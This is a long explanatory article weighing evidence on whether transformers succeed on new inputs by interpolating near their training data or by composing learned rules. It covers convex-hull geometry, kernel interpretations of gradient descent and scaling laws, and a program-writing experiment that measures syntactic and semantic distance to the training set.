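# Do Transformers Succeed on New Inputs Only Near Their Training Data? The Evidence for Interpolation

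## What it means to interpolate or to compose a solution

Transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, correctly answer many questions that appear nowhere in their training data, and researchers disagree about how. According to the interpolation account, a model succeeds on a new input mainly by blending what it learned from nearby training examples. According to the composition account, a model can solve a new problem by combining learned parts or applying a learned rule, even if it saw no similar examples.

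Suppose someone has memorised a long list of sums that doesn't include 47 + 38. They could average the answers to four neighbouring sums (46 + 38 = 84, 48 + 38 = 86, 47 + 37 = 84 and 47 + 39 = 86), which gives the correct answer, 85. Or they could add the columns, getting 15 from 7 + 8, writing 5 and carrying 1, then getting 8 from 4 + 3 + 1, which also gives 85. Because both methods work, a test made of sums scattered among the memorised ones can't show which one they used.

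If every sum whose first number is above 40 is removed from the list, the nearest remaining sums to 47 + 38 are 40 + 38 = 78 and those around it. Blending them gives something close to 78, since an average never exceeds the largest number that goes into it. Column addition still gives 85, as long as the list contains the pieces: 37 + 28 contains 7 + 8 with its carry, and 40 + 38 contains 4 + 3. But if only the sums with a first number in the forties are removed, both methods can give the right answer. A straight line from 39 + 38 = 77 to 50 + 38 = 88 still passes through 85 when the first number is 47, because addition is a straight-line function. Researchers have run such tests by removing blocks of sums from a transformer's training data, and anyone who does so has to work out first what blending would predict.

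François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, thinks transformers interpolate. In the textbook Deep Learning with Python, Chollet and Matthew Watson (2025) describe training a transformer on hundreds of thousands of digit strings such as "4 3 5 7 + 8 9 3 6". Its accuracy becomes very high but never perfect, which they attribute to the model guessing between data points instead of carrying digits. That explanation is possible, but a model that carried digits and occasionally made mistakes would also have high but imperfect accuracy.

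### Training, embeddings and distributions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an input, with similar inputs getting similar lists. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from different positions in the text, and a second step transforms the list at each position separately. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token more probable. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

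Whether two inputs are near each other depends on the space in which we measure distance. As strings of characters, 47+38 and 38+47 differ in four of five positions, but as unordered pairs of numbers they are identical. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives another example, from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a three-layer network (not a transformer) to return whatever number it received, using only a small set of even numbers. The network worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8. But if the network reads numbers in binary, every even number ends in 0, so an odd number ends in a digit that never occurred in that position during training.

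The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which different inputs occur in the training data. Its support is the region of possible inputs to which it gives any probability. An input is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different distribution. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The frequencies may change while the support stays the same, as when a model trains on mostly small sums and a few large ones, and the test reverses the mix. Or the test may come from outside the support, as with sums above 40 when training had none. A sum that could have been in the training data but happened not to be is new, but still in-distribution. Most ordinary test questions are new only in this sense. The distinction is hard to apply to the largest commercial models because, as Voigt and colleagues point out, nobody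 outside the company can inspect the training data.

The manifold hypothesis offers a reason why interpolation might work on data as complicated as images or text. It holds that real data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible inputs. For example, averaging two images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel usually produces a smudge, but one digit can be changed into another along the manifold through a series of small alterations, each of which leaves a legible digit. Manning's *Fundamentals of machine learning*, a publisher's preview of a textbook chapter, uses this hypothesis to explain the success of deep networks, saying that a network learns an approximation of the manifold and interpolates along it. An input can therefore lie between training examples on the manifold but outside the region they enclose in raw pixels, which is why some researchers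 call the same prediction interpolation and others call it extrapolation.

### The statistical sense of the word

Statisticians use "interpolation" differently. They say a model interpolates when its curve passes through every training point exactly, whatever it does elsewhere. It puzzled them that such a model can still predict well after fitting even the noise. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) calculates how much the noise adds to the prediction error. Suppose each observation is a true value plus random noise with variance σ². A model that fits exactly reproduces the noise in its training point. Its expected squared error on a fresh observation at the same place is 2σ², because the old noise and the new noise both contribute. Predicting with the true value would give an expected squared error of σ².

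Sums have no noise, so fitting them exactly does no harm. But we can't infer the method from an exact fit, because the memorised list with averages in its gaps and the column procedure both reproduce every training sum. Both therefore interpolate in the statistical sense. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) makes the corresponding point about curves in general, that a function passing through all its data can be used for inputs inside or outside the region the data cover.

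The literature does mix the two senses of interpolation, fitting the training data exactly and predicting from similarity to it. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) cites Mikhail Belkin's work on exact fitting alongside Chollet's in the dispute over whether transformers merely predict from similarity. There is some reason to group them, because the kernel methods central to Belkin's work can do both. But a network's perfect fit to its training set is not evidence for the interpolation account.

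### Three strengths of the interpolation account

People who say that transformers "only interpolate" may mean any of three things, and evidence that sinks one can leave another untouched.

The boldest claim is that transformers cannot, even in principle, do anything but interpolate. The argument starts from the structure of a network, which Chollet and Watson describe as a static chain of simple, continuous geometric transformations, well suited to perception and very poorly suited to discrete steps such as carrying in arithmetic. Freeborn makes this description exact for a simple and common type of network whose units compute max(0, *z*). Such a network divides the space of inputs into flat-sided regions, and in region *k* its output is *A*ₖ*x* + *b*ₖ. The whole function is therefore a great many flat patches joined at their edges, which, taken literally, is curve fitting.

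But a curve made of flat patches can agree with a discrete rule at every point where the rule applies. Let *s* be the sum of two digits. Then max(0, *s* − 9) − max(0, *s* − 10) equals 0 for every whole number up to 9 and 1 for every whole number from 10 upwards. This is the carry, and two units are enough to compute it. Continuity therefore does not rule out carrying, so the argument has to rest on network size and training. According to the textbook, for most tasks either no network of reasonable size would work or training would not find one.

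To refute the impossibility claim, it is enough to show one transformer, trained by the usual method, that gets the right answer where blending neighbours demonstrably gives the wrong one. Gray constructed such a case with small models. Gray says the result rules out "the strongest architectural form" of the interpolation account but leaves open when large language models do the same.

The default claim is that a transformer may be able to learn rules and yet succeed at most of what people ask of it through resemblance to its training data. Gray does not dispute that transformers often default to pattern matching. Because the claim is about proportions, no single demonstration can overturn it. Overturning it would take a broad sample of ordinary tasks on which accuracy held up without close training examples, or an inspection of models' internal computations that found rules at work in most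 of them. The proportion may also change from one model to the next, so a measurement on a 2023 model is weak evidence about a 2026 one.

The distance claim is weaker still. It is that success tends to fall as inputs get further from the training data, whatever the mechanism. Voigt and colleagues report a performance drop of over 30% when their transformers had to write programs with unfamiliar structures. Yousefzadeh and Mollick cite a similar decline that Webb and colleagues found in 2020, in a small non-transformer network trained to continue sequences of pictures of simple shapes. The claim would be false if accuracy on equally difficult problems stayed level as distance grew.

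The condition about difficulty matters because longer problems give a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model adds by columns and gets each column right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will be right on about 98% of two-column sums and about 82% of twenty-column sums. If its training data held only short sums, its accuracy would fall with distance from that data even though the model was not blending anything. The distance claim and the composition account can therefore both be true, and a fall in accuracy with distance does not decide between interpolation and composition.

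### What the composition account requires

On the composition account, a model still needs training data to learn the parts of a solution, just as nobody can add columns without knowing what 7 + 8 is. But the model does not also need a training example that closely resembles the whole problem.

The claim that transformers compose solutions also has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version holds that some transformers solve some tasks by combining parts or applying rules, which is the denial of the impossibility claim. It is hard to refute outright, because a failed experiment can always be blamed on the particular model or training run. Repeated failures would count heavily against it, provided the models had demonstrably mastered every part and only the combination was new. The stronger version holds that large language models ordinarily work this way. It could be tested on the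 same sample of everyday tasks as the default claim, and it would be false if accuracy collapsed wherever the training data lacked similar examples, even when the models had mastered all the parts.

Freeborn uses compression to distinguish having a rule from having a list. Let *L*(*D*) be the length of the shortest plain listing of the data, *L*(*H*) the length of a hypothesis, and *L*(*D* | *H*) the length of what must still be recorded once the hypothesis is given. The hypothesis captures a regularity when *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*). For example, column addition replaces the 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers with 100 single-digit sums and an instruction for carrying. Freeborn adds that compression is not enough, since a misleading shortcut can also compress the data; the regularity has to persist in fresh data from the same source. Storing some of the 8,100 sums and estimating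 the rest by averaging is also compression, so the measure distinguishes column addition and averaging from rote memory better than it distinguishes them from each other.

Either account can also be defined so loosely that no result could count against it. Gray notes that one can always design a representation in which the missing answer lies between known ones, but that doing so requires knowing the answer. Arranging sums by their totals, for instance, puts 42 + 43 at the same point as 47 + 38, so the nearest neighbour gives the correct answer, but making that arrangement requires adding the numbers first. Similarly, if single letters count as parts, every written sentence is a composition. A fair test has to specify the space and the parts before the results are seen.

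One account also doesn't have to explain everything a model does. Freeborn expects a single system to combine some memorisation with a real grasp of structure. For example, a model could easily have memorised the answer to 25 + 25 and still work out 47 + 38 by carrying the one.

### Where the two accounts come from

Chollet used the phrase "local generalization" in *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on The Keras Blog. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defined it as the ability to handle new points from a known distribution, within one task or a well-scoped set of tasks, given a dense enough sampling of examples. The paper placed two levels above it: broad generalization, which would let a household robot make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and extreme generalization, which would handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.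 Chollet also predicted in the 2017 post that no amount of data would let a deep network turn a written product description into working code. The prediction was wrong, since transformers now do this every day, but skill at programming does not by itself show whether a model blends old programs or composes new ones.

Chollet has since narrowed the claim. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on ARC-AGI, Chollet's collection of unfamiliar grid puzzles. According to the textbook, o3 showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence. The textbook attributes this to methods that search or learn during the test, and still applies the original claim to fixed networks without them. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) names the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves a program for a single task, as the defining theme of 2025.

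The other common phrase is "approximate retrieval", which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati used in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). He argued that language models rebuild something like a stored text word by word, rather than fetching the text itself as a database would. His evidence came from Blocks World, a puzzle about restacking blocks in a required order. GPT-4 produced correct plans 30% of the time. When Kambhampati's group disguised the names of the objects and actions but kept the logic intact, GPT-4's performance fell sharply, while conventional planning programs had no trouble. This is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 was only retrieving, because odd names also make a problem harder to read, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

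The idea behind the composition account predates transformers. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that human thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explained this by supposing that thoughts have parts, which the mind rearranges according to rules. They argued that nothing in the neural networks of their day guaranteed this pattern unless the network implemented a system of symbols and rules. According to the composition account, training can produce this ability to rearrange parts according to rules.

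## Geometry: when a new input counts as near the training data

Testing whether models succeed only near their training data requires a definition of "near". One candidate uses the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all the training points. For numbers on a line, the hull is the range from the lowest to the highest, and for points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In any number of dimensions, a point *z* lies in the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of training points, *z* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) sets out the routine calculation for checking whether such weights exist.

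Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a prediction interpolation if the new point lies in the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation if it doesn't. They argue that in more than about 100 dimensions a new point almost never lies in the hull. They conclude that image classifiers, which do very well on such data, are extrapolating, and that hull membership is a poor guide to how well a model will perform.

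### Why new points fall outside the hull

The theorem they use concerns *N* training points spread evenly at random through a ball in *d* dimensions. As they state it, when *d* grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull tends to 0 if *N* is below 2^(*d*/2)/*d* and to 1 if *N* is above it. For *d* = 100 the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion points. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images, each consisting of 3,072 numbers.

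The theorem is correct about small training sets but wrong about large ones. Its threshold comes from a 1988 result by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi about a different event, that at least one of *N* points falls inside the hull of the rest. With trillions of points, that event is far more likely than a particular new point falling inside the hull, because any of the trillions could be the one inside. A new point can't be inside the hull unless some training point lies farther out in its direction. Almost all the volume of a 100-dimensional ball is close to the surface, and the slice of the ball beyond a typical point holds only about one part in 10⁹⁵ of the volume. To have a typical new point inside its hull, the training set would therefore need something like 10⁹⁵ points, which makes the paper's conclusion stronger.

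The number of points needed also depends on the shape of the data. Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid proved in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* that the convex hull of randomly chosen corners of an *n*-dimensional cube fills nearly the whole cube once there are more than about 1.213ⁿ of them. For 100 dimensions, the threshold is roughly 240 million corners, a feasible size for a data set. For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 10²⁵⁷.

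The number of training points needed for a new point to fall inside their convex hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, so the data manifold has a low dimension, but that doesn't help new images fall inside the hull. If the training points lie on a circle, for example, a new point on the same circle is always outside the polygon that joins them, even though the circle is one-dimensional. Balestriero and colleagues ran simulations with a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and the number of points needed still grew exponentially with the number of those dimensions.

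They then examined ResNet18, an image network that isn't a transformer, which represents each image by 512 numbers. They picked some of those numbers at random and checked what share of test images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30.

These results rule out the idea that image networks work because test images fall inside the hull, but they don't rule out the interpolation account. A program could store every training image and give each new image the label of the most similar stored one. By the hull definition, this program would extrapolate on practically every test image, even though it labels each one using only the nearest training image.

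### How far outside the hull the test images are

A point can be outside the hull and still very close to it. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, therefore measured each test image's distance from the hull by searching for the weighted average of training images closest to it. Every CIFAR-10 test image was outside the hull. The farthest was about 3,500 units away in pixel space, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter of 13,621. For comparison, two training images are 4,838 units apart on average, and the closest two are 701 apart. Random points in the same space would have been much farther from the hull, so the test images are related to the training images.

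Moving a test image into the convex hull of the training data can make it harder to classify. Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the closest point in the hull, and an image network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. The replacements are mixtures of training photographs, and most are so indistinct that a person would struggle to classify them too. Averages of photographs mostly lie off the data manifold, which is a good reason not to assume that points inside the hull resemble the training data.

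Distance in pixel space is an imperfect measure of nearness because, as Yousefzadeh points out, moving a cat from one side of a photograph to the other can change the pixels a great deal without changing the right answer. But test images also lay outside the training set's convex hull when each image was represented by the 64 numbers that a trained ResNet computes just before its final classification. Yousefzadeh took this as evidence against the idea that networks find a low-dimensional manifold and interpolate on it.

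### Bonnasse-Gahot's reply

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that counting a layer's units overstates how many independent ways its activity can vary. For example, two units might respond to positions along a line, each most strongly at a different position. As the position moves from one training point to another, the two activities trace a curve in a plane. Every position in between is inside the hull of the training points on the line but outside it in the plane, because the curve bends away from the straight segment between those points.

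To find the underlying dimensions, Bonnasse-Gahot trained several small networks, none of them transformers, to recognise handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. Each had 128 units in its last hidden layer. After training, he froze the network and fitted an autoencoder, a second network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and tries to rebuild it, to the activities of those 128 units. The middle layer had 2, 4, 8 or 16 units. He passed the rebuilt activities to the original network's output layer and measured its accuracy. If accuracy with eight middle units was as good as before, eight numbers must carry everything the network used to choose a category. The method gave the right number of dimensions on artificial data where he already knew it.

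Four to eight dimensions were enough, and the more accurate networks needed fewer. In those spaces, the vast majority of test images fell inside the hull of the training images, so the networks were interpolating by the hull definition.

This is not very surprising, because ten probabilities that add up to 1 contain only nine free numbers. Any good ten-way classifier can therefore have a last layer with few underlying dimensions, whatever the earlier layers do. With so few dimensions, tens of thousands of training points automatically surround most new points. In Balestriero and colleagues' ten-dimensional samples, between 81% and 95% of test images were inside the convex hull of the training images. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so this argument gives no reason to expect its last layer to have only eight dimensions.

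In the 16-dimensional spaces, only about half of the test images were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare hull membership with nearest-neighbour distance as predictors of whether the network would be right. Distance was the better predictor, and the effect of hull membership was inconsistent across cases. A point inside the hull but far from every training example was more likely to be misclassified, while a point just outside but close to an example was likely to be classified correctly. Barbiero and colleagues had foreseen that this could happen where the training points are sparse, although they expected the hull to be a fair guide in most practical cases. The simplest type of network was an exception on CIFAR-10, where it performed poorly and didn't follow Bonnasse-Gahot's pattern on every measure of distance.

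Bonnasse-Gahot regards a decline in performance with distance from the training data as typical of interpolation. This decline is good evidence for the distance claim in small image networks, but unusual images also tend to be difficult. A 7 written so badly that it looks like a 1 will be far from most of the 7s in the training set, and it would be hard for any classifier to identify.

### Why distance should matter for smooth functions

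There is a general reason to expect better answers close to the training data. Suppose that the correct answer *f* changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance moved through the input space, and that the model's output *g* changes by at most *M*. Suppose also that the model is exactly right at some training point. At a new point a distance *r* away, the correct answer has moved by at most *Lr* and the model's by at most *Mr*, so

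|*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ (*L* + *M*)*r*.

The bound holds whether the model averages nearby training examples, carries digits or does something else. It only limits how large the error can be, so the error doesn't have to grow with distance, and a program that adds by columns has no error at any distance. The bound is also useless for a function whose output changes abruptly between nearby inputs. If the task is to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, changing a single symbol reverses the answer, so the closest training example is as likely to have the wrong answer as the right one.

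The distance from a new input to its nearest training example depends on the number of dimensions. If a *d*-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 is divided into *n* equal cubic cells with one training point in each, every cell has volume 1/*n* and sides of length *n*^(−1/*d*). The typical distance from a new point to its nearest neighbour shrinks at the same rate as *n* grows. Halving that distance takes 2^*d* times as much data, which is 4 times as much in two dimensions, 1,024 times in ten and about 10³⁰ times in 100. No training set could fill a 100-dimensional space this way. If transformers succeed on new inputs because those inputs have close neighbours in the training data, then either the data vary in many fewer dimensions or the relevant distance isn't the one between raw inputs.

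### Scaling laws and the dimension of text

A language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls roughly as *n*^(−α), where *n* is the amount of training data and α is a constant. Researchers call this a scaling law. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024) used the geometry of the data to predict α.

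They assume that the inputs lie on a *d*-dimensional manifold and that the function to be learned is smooth in the sense above, with a limit on its slope. The squared error then has two parts. A transformer of size *N* can approximate the function with a squared error of about *N*^(−2/*d*), because a larger network can divide the manifold into finer patches. But a larger network also needs more data to fit its weights, which adds about *N*/*n*. The two parts balance when *N* is about *n*^(*d*/(*d*+2)), and the total squared error is then at most of order *n*^(−2/(*d*+2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With *d* = 10, the bound on the error itself falls as *n*^(−1/12), so halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as much data, compared with about 1,000 times to halve the distance.

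To test the prediction, Havrilla and Liao trained language models with 125 million parameters on web text, database code and simple synthetic stories. They estimated *d* from the distances between neighbouring token embeddings in the last layer of a trained model. The measured values of α were between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predicted values were within 0.02 of them.

That is close for such an abstract theory, but the test wasn't very demanding, because any dimension from 12 to 18 gives an α between 0.10 and 0.14. Stronger evidence comes from the synthetic stories, which had the lowest estimated dimension of the three data sets and the fastest improvement, as the theory requires. Predictions of how loss falls with network size were less accurate. The estimated dimension also depends somewhat on the model that supplies the embeddings. For one large text collection, it rose from about 16 to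 20 as the model grew from 410 million to 12.8 billion parameters.

Even a perfect match would not show how trained models make their predictions. The transformer that Havrilla and Liao construct in their proof uses a simple local formula for each region, but the experiments don't show that trained models do the same. If a model learned separate rules one at a time, the most common first, its loss could also fall as a power of the amount of training data, provided the frequencies of those rules followed a power law. Loss can't distinguish the two accounts because it is averaged over new text from the training distribution, where both predict success.

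### The kernel view

Another argument for interpolation starts from the training procedure and makes no assumption about the data. A kernel machine is a predictor that stores its training examples and compares each new input with all of them. It computes

*f*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) + *b*,

where the kernel *K* measures similarity and the *a*ᵢ are fixed weights. Pedro Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that deep networks are approximately equivalent to this method, which he describes as one that "simply memorizes the data".

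The derivation is short. In gradient descent, the standard training method, each example pushes the network's weights in the direction that reduces the error on that example. The same push changes the output for every other input *x*. The change is proportional to the product ∇*g*(*x*) · ∇*g*(*x*ᵢ), where ∇*g*(*x*) lists how much the output for *x* would change if each weight changed slightly. The product is large when the same weights affect both outputs in the same way. Adding up all the pushes gives

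final output for *x* = initial output for *x* − (η/*n*) Σ Σ *e*ᵢ ∇*g*(*x*) · ∇*g*(*x*ᵢ),

where the sums run over training steps and examples, η is the step size and *e*ᵢ measures the error on example *i* at that step. The result looks like a kernel machine whose similarity measure is the product of gradients.

But the equation is exact only for infinitely small steps, a limitation that *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* also points out. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) derives a version for ordinary steps, with a leftover error that depends on the squares of the step sizes. This version still assumes that every step uses the whole training set, whereas real training uses small batches. Also, putting the equation into Domingos's form makes each *a*ᵢ depend on the new input *x*, which an ordinary kernel machine doesn't allow.

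Even where the equation holds, it describes how training changed the output. It doesn't describe what the finished network does with a new input, since the network no longer has the training examples to compare with. Inputs with similar gradients also need not be similar in any ordinary sense. As Domingos notes, they can be far apart in the input space.

Courtois and colleagues illustrate how little we can conclude from the equation. They trained a U-Net, a common type of image network, to fill in a shape given its outline. A simple rule does this perfectly: move along each row of pixels and switch between "outside" and "inside" at every border pixel. The U-Net was almost 100% accurate on shapes like those in its training set. On a more complicated shape, the overlap between its answer and the correct one was only 51% of the area they covered together.

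They also built a small network whose structure matched the rule and trained it on single rows with ten border pixels. On rows with twenty, outside the support of its training distribution, its error was about 10⁻⁷, so it had learned the rule. But slightly widening one of its layers stopped it from learning at all, and adding extra layers raised the error on the longer task to about 1 in 100. Domingos's derivation applies equally to the network that learned the rule and the one that didn't, because gradient descent trained both.

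Attention gives a more literal kernel, although it works on different examples. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, studied transformers that receive several worked examples (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) in the prompt and must predict *y* for a new *x*. They constructed a five-layer transformer that outputs exactly

Σ exp(−‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²/*h*²) *y*ᵢ / Σ exp(−‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²/*h*²).

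This is an average of the example answers that gives nearer examples more weight, and *h* sets how quickly the weight drops with distance. Statisticians call it kernel smoothing, and it is a straightforward case of interpolation.

To test whether training leads to something similar, Shen and colleagues trained small transformers on 50,000 tasks involving smooth functions on a sphere. The correlation between the attention weights and the kernel weights averaged 0.86 with four examples in the prompt and 0.67 with thirty-two, so the transformers did learn something resembling kernel smoothing on these tasks. The evidence from language is much weaker. The researchers gave five sentences to GPT-2, an early language model, and sorted the weights from one part of its last attention layer from highest to lowest. They saw a curve with "some kernel shape", but any list of numbers sorted that way slopes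 downwards.

More importantly, the examples in these experiments are in the prompt. A transformer that averages over them may have learned averaging as a general procedure, which it then applies to functions that were not in its training data. It would then be interpolating among the examples in the prompt, but by applying a learned rule rather than by interpolating among its training data.

### Choosing the space after training

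The interpolation account risks becoming impossible to refute if its defenders can choose how to measure distance after seeing what a model can do. A space built from the answers can put a new input at distance zero from a training example. If sums are arranged by their totals, for example, a new sum is at distance zero from any training sum with the same total, even if the model worked it out digit by digit, carrying as needed.

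A network's later layers can come close to that space, although nobody openly proposes using it. The last hidden layer of a classifier serves to group inputs with the same answer, so finding correct answers near one another there is little evidence of how the network reached them. Courtois and colleagues show that the gradient space has a similar problem. When a network's last layer is a weighted sum, as it usually is, the gradients include the numbers that go into that sum. Some fixed weighting of the gradients therefore reproduces the network's output exactly. If the network classifies every example correctly, a flat boundary in gradient space must separate the classes, whatever method the network uses.

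Measurements in a learned space can still be informative. Bonnasse-Gahot fitted the autoencoder to the training images alone, so the test images would have contradicted the distance claim if errors had been just as common close to the training examples as far from them. But such a measurement can't distinguish blending from composition. A model might use carrying in its early layers to compute 47 + 38, then place the result beside other sums equal to 85. An observer who looked only at the last layer would see an input with very close neighbours.

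Researchers therefore have to choose the space, the measure of distance and the method of blending before the test, such as averaging the answers of the five nearest training examples. Only the three together predict an answer that can turn out wrong. A different space suggested afterwards is a new claim and needs a new test.

Each choice of space comes with an assumption about what makes inputs alike.

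| Space | Two inputs are near when | What the choice assumes | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels or characters | they match position by position | small surface changes rarely alter the answer | moving an object changes many pixels but not its name |
| Form or behaviour of programs | their structure is similar, or they do similar things | the chosen kind of similarity is the one the model relies on | programs can look different and do the same thing |
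| Embeddings from a separate model | that model gives them similar lists of numbers | both models group inputs in the same way | the separate model may have worked out part of the answer |
| A layer of the tested model | the layer represents them similarly | the layer reflects resemblance between inputs | inputs with the same answer gather there under any method |
| Gradients | training on one would change the output for the other | influence during training amounts to resemblance | the kernel equation also covers networks that learned a rule |

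The spaces at the top of the table are the easiest to specify in advance, but those at the bottom are closer to what the model uses. Measuring distance in more than one space helps with this trade-off. For programs, a researcher can measure syntactic and semantic distance separately and see which one accuracy varies with.

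## A program-writing experiment that measured distance to the training set

Voigt and colleagues measured both distances for small transformers that write arithmetic programs. They generated all the training data themselves, so they could calculate how far each test program was from the nearest training program. Accuracy fell when the test programs had unfamiliar structures, but not when they had unfamiliar behaviour. They concluded that the models retrieve and blend what they have seen rather than compose programs from first principles, which is a stronger claim than their measurements justify.

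### The programs and the task

The programs are expressions in one variable, *x*. An expression can be *x* itself, a function (sin, cos, exp, log or square root) of an expression, or two expressions joined by +, −, × or /. One example is exp(cos(*x* × *x*)). The grammar has no numerals, but expressions can still represent some numbers, since *x* − *x* is 0 and exp(*x* − *x*) is 1. If functions count as operators, the grammar allows 9 expressions with one operator, 117 with two and 1,845 with three.

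Voigt and colleagues listed every program with up to six operators and discarded those, such as log(*x* − *x*), that gave too few valid results for inputs between −10 and 10. About 7 million programs remained. Many compute the same function in different ways, such as exp(*x*) × exp(*x*) and exp(*x* + *x*), and the main experiment kept all these versions.

In each problem, the transformer receives 1,000 input-output pairs from a hidden program and has to write a program that reproduces them. Its program is correct if it gives the right output for all 1,000 inputs, even if its code differs from the hidden program's. The measure of success is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, so pass@1 is the success rate for a single attempt.

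Each model in the main experiment was trained on 1 million programs and tested on 1,000 others. The largest models had eight layers and represented each token with 384 numbers, so they had roughly 14 million weights if their proportions were typical. The published scores are averages over five runs.

This task is difficult for such a small network. The model writes the outermost operation first, so for exp(cos(*x* × *x*)) it has to choose exp before writing anything else. The numbers it receives have also been passed through the function tanh, which maps them into the range from −1 to 1. If tanh is applied exactly as described, 6 and 8 become almost indistinguishable, since both map to within 0.00002 of 1. At ordinary computer precision, outputs of 50 and 500 become identical. Some of the failures may therefore come from lost information rather than distance from the training data.

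### Two distances between programs

Voigt and colleagues measured the syntactic distance between programs by comparing their syntax trees, in which each operator is a node and the expressions it applies to hang below it. They cut each tree into small overlapping pieces called PQ-grams, which Augsten, Böhlen and Gamper (2010) proposed in *The pq-Gram Distance between Ordered Labeled Trees* for matching records from different databases. Each piece has a stem of *p* nodes, running down the tree, and a base of *q* neighbouring nodes directly below the stem. Blank nodes fill the gaps at the edges so that every real node appears in at least one piece, as Shindo, Nishino and colleagues (2020) explain in *Metric Learning for Ordered Labeled Trees with pq-grams*. Comparing trees this way is much faster than calculating how many insertions, deletions and replacements would turn one into the other.

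With *p* = 1 and *q* = 2, the program sin(*x* × (*x* × *x*)) has eleven pieces. Two contain sin: (sin, blank, ×) and (sin, ×, blank). The other nine describe *x* × (*x* × *x*), so replacing sin with cos changes only the two that contain sin.

A fixed formula called a hash function then assigns each kind of piece to a slot in a long list, which records how many pieces fall into each slot. A standard technique called singular value decomposition (SVD) compresses the list to 32 numbers while keeping as much of the variation between programs as possible. Voigt and colleagues scaled each program's 32 numbers so that their squares add up to 1. The syntactic distance between two programs is the straight-line distance between their scaled sets of numbers, treated as points. Because of the scaling, the distance depends mostly on the proportions of different pieces and less on the programs' lengths.

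For the semantic distance, they ran each program on evenly spaced inputs, subtracted the average output and divided by the standard deviation. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), a technique closely related to SVD, to reduce each program's results to 32 numbers, and again measured the straight-line distance between points. Before this compression, the squared distance between two programs is 2*N*(1 − *r*), where *N* is the number of inputs and *r* is the correlation between the two sets of outputs. Programs are therefore close when their output curves have similar shapes.

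Two programs can be close in one space and far apart in the other. The table leaves out the compression to 32 numbers, so the study's distances would differ somewhat. Without the compression, two programs that share no pieces are about 1.41 apart syntactically.

| Programs | Shared pieces | Syntactic distance | Correlation of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(*x* × (*x* × *x*)) and cos(*x* × (*x* × *x*)) | 9 of 11 in each | 0.46 | 0 |
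| exp(*x*) × exp(*x*) and exp(*x* + *x*) | 2, out of 9 and 7 | 1.15 | 1 |

The sine and cosine programs differ by one symbol, but their outputs have a correlation of exactly 0 over inputs placed symmetrically around zero, because only the sine program's output changes sign when *x* does. The two exponential programs have little structure in common but always give the same answer. Voigt and colleagues compared 1,000 programs of up to four operators, using simpler measures of distance, and found many pairs with similar code and very different outputs.

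Each distance also leaves out some real differences. With one-node stems, sin(cos(sin(exp(sin(*x*))))) and sin(exp(sin(cos(sin(*x*))))) have the same pieces, so their syntactic distance is zero. The semantic distance between *x* and *x* + *x* is also zero, because both are rising straight lines, but a model that wrote one when the answer was the other would fail. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses a different semantic distance, based on the share of test inputs on which two programs disagree. By that measure, *x* and *x* + *x* are almost as far apart as two programs can be.

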